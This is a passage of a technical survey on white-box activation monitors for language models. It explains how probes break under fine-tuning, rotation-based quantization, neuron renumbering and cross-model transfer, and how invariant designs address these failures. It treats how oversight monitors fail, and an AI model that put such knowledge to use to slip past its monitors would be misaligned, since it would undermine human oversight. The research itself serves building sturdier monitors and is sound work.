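Developers often fine-tune or compress a model after training a monitor on it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that most studies test a monitor only on the model it was developed for. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights gradually, so it doesn't renumber the neurons. But it changes the model's outputs, so it isn't an exact symmetry, and a monitor that respects exact symmetries may still fail after fine-tuning.

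A probe can fail after its model is fine-tuned. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested fixed probes on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. Ordinary probes became unreliable after the models were fine-tuned to refuse, while quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) caused no comparable drop in reliability. The fine-tuned models may still represent the difference between safe and unsafe prompts, but the old probes may no longer detect it correctly.

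Retraining a model from scratch, by contrast, starts from new random weights, so the roles are again distributed randomly among the neurons in each layer. A monitor that depends on how the neurons are numbered will almost certainly fail on the retrained model. A monitor that ignores the numbering avoids this problem, but other differences between the two models could still make it fail.

Hidden states also change size between model families. A probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to a hidden state with 5,120 coordinates, however they are ordered. Invariant operations such as summing over all neurons work for any number of neurons, which is a practical reason to use them in a monitor meant for new model families. How well such monitors transfer has to be measured.

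In both of these cases the developer could train a new probe, which takes little effort if labelled examples are available. For some tasks, such as detecting deception, they aren't available until someone has collected responses from the new model and worked out which are deceptive. Invariance is most useful when a monitor has to work before anyone has done this.

### Rotated copies of the same model

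Some quantization methods do apply an exact symmetry, and they apply it to models that people actually use. Quantization rounds each number to a whole multiple of a step size. A common 4-bit scheme allows multiples from −7 to 7, so the largest number in a vector determines the step. One outlier makes the step too coarse for the other numbers. Take the hidden state

$$h = (13.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5)$$

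The step is 13.5/7, or about 1.93, and the last three numbers all round to zero. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, solve this problem by rotating the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size. For four coordinates, one such matrix is

$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation turns $h$ into (7, 6, 7, 7). The step is now 1, and rounding loses nothing, though real hidden states still lose some precision. QuaRot also randomizes the signs in the matrix. It merges the rotation into the weights before rounding them, so rotating the residual stream takes no extra time when the model runs. In Llama-2-70B, the method stored weights, activations and cached keys and values in 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy.

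Suppose a probe reads the second coordinate of $h$. It gets 0.5 from the original model and 6 from the rotated one, although the two models give identical outputs apart from rounding error. The hidden state still has the expected number of coordinates, so the code runs without an error.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) shortens hidden states by applying rotations chosen so that the first coordinates carry most of the variation, then deleting the last ones. This removes up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2-70B while keeping 99% of its performance. Only the rotation is an exact symmetry. A probe trained on the original model would have too many weights for the shortened hidden states, so the failure would at least be obvious.

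Some quantization methods leave a model's residual stream rotated, and others don't. Red Hat (2025) describes two options in LLM Compressor, a tool for preparing models to run in vLLM. One, which follows QuaRot and its successor SpinQuant, merges rotations into the weights and leaves the residual stream rotated. The other, QuIP, rotates each layer's results back, so the hidden states keep their original coordinates. vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy* lists both options as supported and gives instructions for QuIP.

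Two quantized copies of one model can also have different rotations. *SpinQuant* found that some random rotations led to accuracy up to 13 points higher than others after quantization, so the method learns its rotations instead of choosing them at random. Meta has used it to quantize Llama models and offers code that developers can use to quantize their own fine-tuned versions.

A rotated copy calls for an invariant monitor only if the monitor's operator does not know about the rotation or cannot undo it. Whoever makes the copy knows $Q$ and can repair a linear probe by rotating its weights in the same way. Retraining the probe on the same texts also works. Yao and colleagues note that rotations do not change the usual penalty on a probe's squared weights, though general linear changes can, so training on rotated states gives the correspondingly rotated probe. An operator who can run both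 copies but does not know $Q$ could estimate it by comparing their hidden states on the same texts, which need no labels.

### What invariance gains

A monitor for many differently numbered models can learn from examples that the numbering is irrelevant, or its designer can build this in. Building it in should reduce the number of examples needed. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate the benefit exactly for linear regression. Each of $n$ examples has $d$ independent inputs drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the linear function is itself invariant. They fit weights by least squares and then average the weights over all the transformations in the group. If the group swaps two inputs, for example, the weights (3, 1) become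 (2, 2). When $n>d+1$, averaging reduces the expected squared error on new data by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1}$$

Here $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions that averaging removes from the space of weights. If the inputs can come in any order, averaging leaves all weights equal, so $\dim A=d-1$. If the only symmetry is a sign flip of one input, then $\dim A=1$. With 4,096 inputs and 10,000 examples, averaging over reorderings reduces the error by $0.69\sigma^2$, which is almost all the error due to limited data, but averaging over the sign flip reduces it by only $0.00017\sigma^2$.

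Invariance helps even with noise-free labels when a probe has fewer training examples than input dimensions, which is common. Least squares then cannot determine all the weights, and averaging over the symmetry removes some of the resulting error.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study a method that fits smooth nonlinear functions. They prove that a finite symmetry group multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group, while a continuous group can reduce the dimension of the problem. However, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the multiplier approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows without limit, and is smaller for any real dataset. In practice, ignoring the order of 32 attention heads would therefore multiply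 the effective number of examples by less than $32!$, which is about $2.6\times10^{35}$.

These results assume that the correct answer does not change under the symmetry. Elesedy and Zaidi's result also assumes that every transformed version of an input is equally likely to occur. The hidden states of one frozen model violate this second assumption, because each occurs in only one version. According to *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025), building in a symmetry may not help in practice if the data do not share it. The theory therefore supports invariance mainly for monitors that developers train and use on many models.

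Averaging a linear probe on the residual stream over all signed permutations sets every weight to zero, because each coordinate can change sign and $w_i$ cancels with $-w_i$. The only linear probe that is invariant to all these permutations therefore gives every text the same score. An invariant monitor that reads the residual stream has to use nonlinear quantities, such as the cosine between the hidden states of two tokens.

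Few experiments measure how much data a network saves by respecting a symmetry. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points in a ring whose labels alternate so that turning it by $1/n$ of a circle leaves them unchanged. An invariant network averages its output over the $n$ turned copies of each point. In theory, the ratio of the examples an ordinary network needs to those the invariant network needs should double whenever $n$ doubles, which gives a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, but the more conservative of two confidence intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a replication on a finer grid of sample sizes gave −0.82. The experiment therefore does not settle how much data the invariant network saves.

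Two other results from the experiment are clearer. A network that averaged over the same number of copies, but rotated by the wrong angles, needed more data than a network with no constraint. The constraint therefore has to match the task, not just have the right strength. Adly also trained an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data. When this network also averaged over rotated copies at test time, it matched the invariant network exactly. A designer can therefore get the benefit without a special architecture by running the monitor on several transformed copies of each input and averaging the results. For a group as large as the reorderings of 32 heads, the monitor can only average over a random sample of the copies, so the invariance is approximate.

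### What invariance costs

*Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) proves for a class of two-layer networks that requiring invariance does not increase the class's complexity, in the sense of how easily it can fit random labels. The cost of invariance lies in what the monitor can no longer express. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, work out this cost by comparing each input with its transformed versions. For an invariant classifier, there are three possibilities:

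- **Correct:** the transformed version also occurs in the data and has the same label.
- **Incorrect:** the transformed version also occurs but has a different label.
- **Extrinsic:** the transformed version never occurs.

An invariant monitor has to give the same verdict on a whole orbit. If the orbit contains both harmful and harmless texts, some of these verdicts are wrong, and the fewest errors come from choosing the more common label. The total error is therefore at least

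$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{orbits }O}\;\min_{y}\sum_{z\in O,\;f(z)\neq y}p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of inputs with internal state $z$, and $f(z)$ is the correct label. The inner sum is the share of inputs that the verdict $y$ gets wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible invariant model can reach this minimum.

As an example, suppose a monitor reads two neurons and ignores their order. A test set of 1,000 texts falls into four orbits:

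| States in the orbit | Texts with the first state | Texts with the second state | Type | Best single verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 30 harmful | 170 harmless | incorrect | harmless | 30 |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 80 harmful | 20 harmless | incorrect | harmful | 20 |
| (6, 2) and (2, 6) | 50 harmful | 50 harmful | correct | harmful | 0 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 600 harmless | none | extrinsic | harmless | 0 |

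A monitor that uses the order can classify every text correctly, while an invariant monitor makes at least 50 errors, or 5%. More data or a larger network would not lower that minimum, because the information is missing from the invariant monitor's input.

An invariant monitor can have a low overall error rate and still miss many or all of the harmful texts. The one in the example misses 30 of the 210 harmful texts, or 14%. Suppose instead that only one text in 10,000 is harmful, and that every harmful text shares an orbit with more common harmless ones. The invariant monitor with the lowest error then never raises an alarm, so it misses every harmful text even though its error rate is 0.01%.

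A designer can correct for this by giving misses more weight. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, calling the first orbit harmless adds 30 × 10 = 300 to the weighted error, while flagging it adds 170. The best invariant monitor now flags the first three orbits, so it misses nothing but raises 190 false alarms.

Wang and colleagues tested their bound on images of printed digits, using a network that ignores quarter turns and reflections. Since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, the theory predicts at most 50% accuracy on these two digits. The network reached 63% on 6 and 76% on 9, compared with about 95% and 96% for an ordinary network. They suggest it exceeded the bound because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. The bound is strict only when transforming one input produces an exact copy of another.

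In a frozen language model, rearranging the 4,096 coordinates of one text's hidden state should almost never produce exactly the hidden state of another text. Most of the symmetry is therefore extrinsic, and the lower bound on error is about zero. But invariance can still do harm, because it may make an easy problem hard.

Building an extrinsic symmetry into a network can reduce its accuracy, although *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three categories, suggests that it may help the network learn. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with four points in three dimensions. The sign of the third coordinate determines the label, so an ordinary linear classifier gets all four points right. A classifier that ignores this sign has to use the other two coordinates, where points with the same label are at opposite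 corners of a square. No straight line separates the two labels there, so a linear classifier gets at most three points right. The effect was similar when a robot had to sort objects to the left and right. A network with built-in left–right symmetry could tell the sides apart only by their shades of grey, and it succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

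The bound assumes that the monitor will see the same kind of data in use as in training. The case for invariance rests on the possibility that it won't. To compare the two, let $q$ be the share of the monitor's future inputs that will come from a transformed copy of the model. Write $e_0$ for an ordinary monitor's error on the original model and $e_1$ for its error on the transformed copy. An exactly invariant monitor has the same error, $e_{\text{inv}}$, on both. If the ordinary monitor does worse on the copy, invariance gives the lower expected error when

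$$q\;>\;\frac{e_{\text{inv}}-e_0}{e_1-e_0}$$

The numerator is how much performance the monitor loses on the original model when it is made invariant. This loss depends largely on how much label information each orbit contains. The denominator is how much performance an ordinary monitor loses because of the change.

In the two-neuron example, $e_0=0$ and $e_{\text{inv}}=5\%$. If someone swaps the neurons, the ordinary monitor misclassifies all 300 texts in the first two orbits. If it still classifies the unfamiliar state (0, 2) as harmless, then $e_1=30\%$, and invariance is worthwhile when more than one-sixth (5/30) of future inputs come from the swapped copy. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the weighted errors total 190 for the invariant monitor and 1,290 for the ordinary monitor on the swapped copy, so the threshold falls slightly, to about 15%.

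For a single frozen model, $q=0$, so invariance is worth having only if it reduces the error on that model, which could happen when labelled examples are scarce. For a rotated copy with a known $Q$, the developer can repair the probe, which leaves no damage for invariance to prevent. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) studies a more general version of this repair, called canonization, which converts every input to a standard member of its orbit before passing it to an ordinary model.

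A monitor for new model families has $q$ close to 1, but the formula overstates the benefit of invariance in this case. Separately trained models differ by more than an exact symmetry, so the invariant monitor's error will also change. The designer has to measure both monitors on models that were not used to train either one. The same applies to fine-tuned descendants.

However, the geometry of one trained set of weights is a real fact about that model, as Yao and colleagues accept. A monitor only has to classify texts correctly on the model it is attached to, so it can use that geometry if the model is frozen.

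This argument also partly applies to retrained models, because training does not choose among equivalent weights at random. Bento and Seabra point out that weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, treats rotated weights equally but not weights related by other linear changes. For example, a neuron in a gated MLP with one up weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 4 has a penalty of 1² + 4² = 17. Doubling the up weight and halving the outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged but reduces the penalty to 2² + 2² = 8, so weight decay favours the second version. Separately trained models may therefore end up with similar scales, and a monitor that uses the size of activations could carry over between them. Weight decay does not determine the signs, because −2 and −2 also give a penalty of 8, and it has no effect on how the neurons are numbered.

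## Neurons and attention heads whose numbering is arbitrary

A monitor meant for several separately trained models has to work under any numbering of their neurons and attention heads. A designer can achieve this in five ways, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

- read a quantity that doesn't depend on the numbering
- sort the values
- match the units to those of a reference model
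- train the monitor on randomly renumbered copies
- build a network that treats the units as a set

### Reading sums and sorting values

The output of an MLP or attention block is a sum over its neurons or heads, so renumbering them doesn't change it, and a monitor that reads this output needs no special design. However, the sum doesn't show what each neuron or head contributed.

Sorting keeps the individual values. The activations (4, 5, 0) and their renumbering (4, 0, 5) both become (5, 4, 0). This works well when the monitor reads one number per neuron. If it reads several, the designer has to choose one to sort by, and a tiny change in that number can reorder the others. Suppose two neurons have activations 5 and 4.9 and outgoing weights 2 and 1. Sorting by activation lists the weights as (2, 1). If the second activation rises to 5.1, the list becomes (1, 2).

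*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) applies sorting to output probabilities. Its monitor, LOS-Net, treats the order of the vocabulary as arbitrary because vocabularies differ in size and order between models, although this order is not an exact symmetry of a single model. For each token in a text, LOS-Net sorts the probabilities of all possible next tokens, keeps the 1,000 largest, and adds the probability and rank of the token that actually came next. A transformer with about a million parameters then turns the sequence into a score in about 10 microseconds. LOS-Net also works with fewer probabilities, which matters for closed models. ChatGPT's interface revealed only the top 20 when Frasca, Bar-Shalom and Maron checked in March 2026.

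LOS-Net detected errors in Mistral-7B's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with an AUROC of 0.73. A similar network without the sorted probabilities reached 0.70, and the best simple statistic, the average probability of the chosen tokens, reached 0.63. LOS-Net can also detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Its AUROC on book excerpts was between 0.89 and 0.96 for four models.

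How well LOS-Net transfers to new models depends on the task. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it to detect one model's training data and applied it directly to another model, it beat every method that doesn't need an additional reference model in 10 of 12 cases. For detecting hallucinations, direct transfer did not beat simple probability statistics. After less than a minute of fine-tuning on the new model, LOS-Net beat them in 15 of 18 cases.

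Sorting discards which word had which probability, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.3, and another has these probabilities reversed. Their sorted lists are the same. If each model picks its most likely word, the added probability and rank are also the same, so LOS-Net cannot distinguish compliance from refusal using this token.

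### Matching units and shuffling them

Matching gives two models a common numbering. For attention heads, a developer can run the reference model and the new model on the same prompts and pair the heads whose attention maps are most similar. A monitor trained on the reference model can then take each new head as input in place of the reference head it was paired with. If the new model is a renumbered copy of the reference model and no two heads have identical attention maps on the prompts, matching recovers the original numbering exactly.

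Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well attention heads match across training runs. They trained 26 small architectures from different random starting weights, 50 times each for models with two to eight layers and five times each for 12-layer models. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention maps, by cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine, and 0.70 is a weaker match than it may seem. The procedure also allows two heads to have the same partner. A monitor would require a one-to-one matching, which could lower the average but not raise it.

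The matches between heads were worst in the middle layers, got worse with longer prompts, and improved when training used weight decay. In deeper layers, the heads that were hardest to match also tended to be more important to the model's function than others in the same layer. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream much more stable than the heads, though matching its coordinates also requires recovering their signs.

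Training on renumbered copies requires no matching. Tran and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 paper by Schürholt and colleagues on networks that take other networks' weights as input. A monitor's developer can shuffle the saved activations instead of rewriting the language model, with the same effect. But the number of possible orders for the 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7B has almost 40,000 digits, so training covers a negligible fraction of them. Shuffling also pushes a linear probe towards equal weights, as averaging over reorderings does, so the probe's output ends up depending only on the sum of the activations, which the developer could have computed directly. A more flexible network can learn more than the sum, but it is only approximately invariant to reordering.

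### A layer that treats neurons as a set

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, build exact invariance into the network. They start with an ordinary layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $\Theta$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry. They prove that the layer is equivariant to every reordering only if all the diagonal entries of $\Theta$ are equal and all the other entries are equal:

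$$\Theta=\lambda I+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,\qquad \text{so}\qquad y_i=\sigma\Big(\lambda x_i+\gamma\sum_j x_j\Big)$$

The diagonal entries must all be equal because any neuron could be in any position. The off-diagonal entries must all be equal because each neuron must respond to every other neuron in the same way, however they are numbered. An ordinary layer for 11,008 neurons would have 121 million weights, while this one has two.

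For our three neurons, take $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=-\tfrac13$, so that the layer subtracts the average activation from each neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&\tfrac23&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-3\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

If neurons 2 and 3 swap places, the input becomes (4, 0, 5) and the output becomes (1, 0, 2), which has the same values in the new order. The outputs sum to 3 in either order, so summing them as the last step makes the network invariant to the swap.

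If each neuron has several features, $x_i$ becomes a vector. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the general form of the layer, in which $L_1$ and $L_2$ are ordinary linear maps:

$$L(X)_i=L_1(x_i)+L_2\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\Big)$$

Zaheer and colleagues also show that every invariant function of a fixed number of units has the form $\rho\big(\sum_i\phi(x_i)\big)$. A network $\phi$ processes each unit separately, and a network $\rho$ processes the sum. The sum needs enough dimensions to preserve the differences between sets. For example, (4, 5, 0) and (6, 2, 1) both have a sum of 9 and a sum of squares of 41, so a monitor that pools only these two quantities cannot tell the sets apart. Adding the sum of cubes (189 and 225) separates them. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, prove that if the sum has even one dimension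 too few, then for some functions the network's worst-case error is no better than that of a constant guess.

The same set network can process any number of units. Zaheer and colleagues trained one to add up at most 10 digits and tested it on up to 100, where it did much better than networks that read the digits as a sequence. Addition suits a network that already computes sums, so a monitor on a larger language model may not do as well. They also propose replacing the sum in the equivariant layer with the maximum, which worked better in some applications. A maximum helps a monitor because thousands of inactive neurons don't dilute one strong activation.

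### Each layer has its own permutation

An engineer can renumber the neurons in each layer independently, so two layers of three neurons have 3! × 3! = 36 joint renumberings. A monitor that pairs neuron 2 of the first layer with neuron 2 of the second respects only the six in which both layers change in the same way. A monitor that pools all six neurons loses track of which layer each activation came from. It gives the same output for all 6! = 720 reorderings, most of which move neurons between layers and would change what the model computes. To respect exactly the 36, a monitor has to encode each layer as a separate set and then combine the results in layer order.

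All tokens in a text, by contrast, share the same numbering. Suppose a monitor reads two neurons on two tokens. In one text, the same neuron fires on both tokens, giving (5, 0) and (5, 0). In another, a different neuron fires on each, giving (5, 0) and (0, 5). Sorting the activations for each token separately makes the two texts look the same. A set encoder can distinguish them by treating each neuron's activations across the whole text as one element. The first text then becomes the set {(5, 5), (0, 0)} and the second {(5, 0), (0, 5)}.

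HiddenProbe, the model introduced in *Finite Probes Suffice*, uses this idea to analyse whole networks. It learns a set of test inputs, the "probes" in its name, and runs the network on all of them. Each neuron's responses form a vector, and the vectors from one layer form a set. A Set Transformer, which uses attention to compare the members of a set, encodes each layer separately. HiddenProbe then joins the layer encodings in order, appends the network's final outputs and predicts a property such as the network's accuracy. For transformers, it reads the outputs of whole blocks, so the numbering of heads does not affect its predictions.

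Reading a network's hidden layers can greatly reduce the number of test inputs needed to determine it. *Finite Probes Suffice* proves that, for MLPs with certain smooth nonlinear functions, n + 1 inputs are enough to determine almost any network whose widest layer has width n. With outputs alone, the proven guarantee requires 2w + 1 inputs, where w is the number of weights.

Tran and colleagues had earlier built a network, Transformer-NFN, that reads a transformer's weights directly. It computes the query–key and value–output products, which don't depend on how a head mixes its coordinates, and adds them up over the heads. It also adds up the MLP weights over the neurons. They tested it on more than 125,000 small transformers, each with two blocks of two heads, that classified either handwritten digits (MNIST) or news articles (AG News). The task was to rank the transformers by accuracy without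 running them on the test data. HiddenProbe later took the same test, but could run the transformers on its own inputs. Kendall's τ measures how well the predicted ranking agrees with the true one, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

| Method | What it reads | τ, MNIST | τ, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | weights | 0.866 | 0.879 |
| Transformer-NFN (2024) | weights | 0.905 | 0.910 |
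| Transformer-NFN, best later version (2026) | weights | 0.911 | 0.914 |
| ProbeGen | outputs on learned inputs | 0.898 | 0.885 |
| HiddenProbe (2026) | block outputs and final outputs on learned inputs | 0.920 | 0.916 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.920 means HiddenProbe ordered 96% of pairs correctly. It also beat ProbeGen on all nine benchmarks of image networks, for example by 0.957 to 0.873 when ranking networks trained on photographs of house numbers. But this comparison shows the value of reading hidden layers, not of invariance. Transformer-NFN also differs from the ordinary MLP in ways other than symmetry, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from respecting the symmetry.

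Both systems evaluate a whole network, so neither is a monitor in the sense used here. A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a system that reads only weights cannot flag a particular text. HiddenProbe's set encoder could take one text's activations instead, but *Finite Probes Suffice* leaves applications to language models for future work.

### Neurons and heads that carry safety signals

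A plain set encoder can't tell which neuron fired, which is a problem if particular neurons carry the signal that the monitor needs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such neurons in six language models. They sampled 10 answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$, with activation $a_j$ and outgoing weights $w_j$, they measured its contribution to the MLP block's output:

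$$c_j=\frac{\lVert a_jw_j\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_k a_kw_k\big\rVert}$$

They averaged this over the tokens that contained the answer. A linear classifier then predicted which answers were wrong, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows accuracy on trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine:

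| Model | Neurons chosen per 100,000 | Trivia: random → chosen | Invented things: random → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 61.7% → 78.4% | 80.9% → 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 61.1% → 81.0% | 57.4% → 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 62.0% → 76.9% | 56.9% → 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 65.2% → 83.6% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 56.1% → 70.1% | 50.6% → 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 68.4% → 82.7% | 69.6% → 96.7% |

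The chosen neurons did better in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on invented things. Amplifying these neurons also generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions.

The contribution $c_j$ already respects two of the exact symmetries. Rescaling a neuron in a gated MLP leaves $a_jw_j$ unchanged, and rotating the residual stream preserves lengths. But the classifier looks up each neuron by its index, so renumbering the neurons breaks it. Adding up the contributions would fix this but make the signal hard to detect. Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 neurons, and the classifier uses about 35 of them. If those 35 made average contributions, doubling those contributions would raise the total by only 0.01%.

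Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B with three sets of questions. Detection again worked on trivia (AUROC 0.811 with nine neurons) and biomedical questions (0.974 with eight), but was weaker on web questions (0.628 with four). The choice of neurons was much less reliable. In their stability checks, 19 of 22 chosen neurons correlated strongly with neurons that the classifier had not chosen, and no neuron was chosen for all three sets. Yet the classifier trained on trivia reached 0.868 on the biomedical questions without retraining. The signal therefore seems to be spread over groups of similar neurons, from which the penalty selects a few. A monitor may not need one specific neuron, but it still has to distinguish these groups from the rest of the layer.

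Cavus and colleagues also found three neurons that were chosen both for trivia in Gemma-3-4B and for biomedical questions in MedGemma-4B, a medical model from the same family. This overlap is possible because fine-tuning doesn't renumber neurons. A monitor meant only for fine-tuned versions of one model therefore shouldn't discard a neuron's index, which is useful information.

Attention heads can carry safety signals too. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compare prompts that differ in a single word, such as requests for instructions to make a "bomb" or a "model". They look for "detection heads", which shift the last token's attention towards the harmful word, and for "refusal heads" and "safety neurons", whose outputs push the residual stream in the direction typical of refusals. They found all three kinds in six models. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal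 heads' contribution more than removing random heads did, and removing the safety neurons weakened it further. Strengthening all three kinds raised the average share of safe responses under an automated jailbreak attack from 43.2% to 69.7%. This is evidence that the units affect refusal and don't just correlate with it.

### Describing a unit instead of numbering it

Chu and colleagues identify heads and neurons by what they do, which suggests how a set encoder could recover the lost information. The designer gives the encoder a description $z_j$ of each neuron along with its current activation $a_j$. Zaheer and colleagues allow for such additional information in their architecture. In the simplest case, the monitor computes

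$$s=\sum_j g(z_j)\,a_j$$

This is a linear probe that uses a learned function $g$ to calculate each neuron's weight from the neuron's description, instead of looking up the weight by index.

For example, suppose a developer runs a model on a fixed collection of prompts and describes each neuron by its average activations on the harmful and harmless ones. These averages are 5 and 0 for neuron 1, and 0 and 5 for neuron 2. Let $g$ be the harmful average minus the harmless one, so $g$ is 5 for neuron 1 and −5 for neuron 2. The monitor multiplies each neuron's activation on a new text by its $g$ and adds the results, so a text with activations (5, 0) scores 25 and one with activations (0, 5) scores −25. A set encoder without the descriptions would give both texts the same score. If someone renumbers the neurons and the developer reruns the prompts, the descriptions move with the neurons and the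 scores stay the same.

The description also has to respect the other symmetries. In a gated MLP, multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 would multiply both $a_j$ and $g(z_j)$ by 10, increasing its contribution to the score a hundredfold. Dividing each neuron's activations by their typical size on the fixed prompts prevents this. Flipping a neuron's sign doesn't change the score, because both $a_j$ and $g(z_j)$ change sign, but it can affect other methods. *NeST* (2026) selects safety neurons by training a linear probe on neuron activations and keeping only those with unusually large positive weights. If the activations come from a gated MLP, flipping a neuron's sign would make its probe weight negative and remove it from the selection, without changing the model's outputs.

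The scores that Chu and colleagues use could serve as descriptions of heads. The score for detection heads depends only on attention maps, so the exact symmetries can only reorder the scores by renumbering the heads. The score for refusal heads is the dot product of a head's output with the refusal direction. Rotating the residual stream rotates both vectors together, which leaves the score unchanged. But the developer has to find the refusal direction again for each new model by running pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

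A description can identify a unit's counterpart in another model only if one exists, and the weak matches in the middle layers suggest that some heads have no close counterpart. The fixed prompts also have to activate the neurons that matter. A neuron that responds only to an unusual jailbreak may look inactive in its description, so the monitor could ignore it even when it fires strongly. Its outgoing weights would still show what it adds to the residual stream, but in coordinates that also differ between models.

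## The basis of the residual stream: rotations, sign flips and meaningful coordinates

Rotating a model's hidden states changes the scores of a fixed linear probe. Retraining the probe on the rotated hidden states may restore the old scores exactly or produce a different classifier, depending on how the developer trains it.

### Invariant scores and equivariant training

Suppose a training method produces the weights $w$ from labelled hidden states. An invertible matrix $A$ then turns every hidden state $h$ into $Ah$, and the developer retrains on the same texts. The method is equivariant to $A$ if the new weights are $A^{-\top}w$, which give every text the same score as before.

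Machine-learning papers often call a method "rotationally invariant" if it is equivariant under all rotations, but the probes it produces don't have invariant scores. These probes must be retrained to work on a rotated copy of the model, while a monitor with an invariant score works without retraining.

As an example, take hidden states with two coordinates. Harmful texts average (2, 1) and harmless texts average (−2, −1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A probe flags a text when $w\cdot h$ is positive. Here are four common ways to choose $w$:

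- Difference in means subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives $\delta=(4,2)$.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this difference for the covariance $\Sigma$ within each class, using $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta=(1,2)$.
- An L2-regularized probe minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(y-w\cdot h)^2$ plus a penalty on the squared weights, here $4(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. The label $y$ is 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.
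- An L1-regularized probe minimizes the same average error plus a penalty on the absolute weights, here $|w_1|+|w_2|$.

Now rotate all the hidden states by 45°, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(x-y,\,x+y)/\sqrt2$, and retrain. Separately, stretch the original hidden states by doubling the second coordinate, and retrain again. A new text with hidden state (−4, 5) gets these scores:

| Training method | Original weights | Original score | Rotated | Stretched |
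|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (4, 2) | −6 | −6 | 24 |
| LDA | (1, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| L2-regularized | (0.115, 0.077) | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.6 |
| L1-regularized | (0.125, 0) | −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

Only LDA gives the same score every time. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed, its score is the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful, so the odds here are about 400 to 1. The other three probes miss this text in the original coordinates. Stretching happens to help these probes because it gives both coordinates the same variance, so all four methods weight the coordinates equally.

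Difference in means fails under stretching because it uses one vector for two purposes. Yao and colleagues point out that a difference between hidden states changes from $\delta$ to $A\delta$, while probe weights have to change from $w$ to $A^{-\top}w$. The two rules agree for rotations, since $A^{-\top}=A$ when $A$ is orthogonal. Doubling a coordinate, however, doubles that entry of the difference, when the probe's weight should halve. LDA avoids the problem because the covariance changes too:

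$$(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\delta=A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

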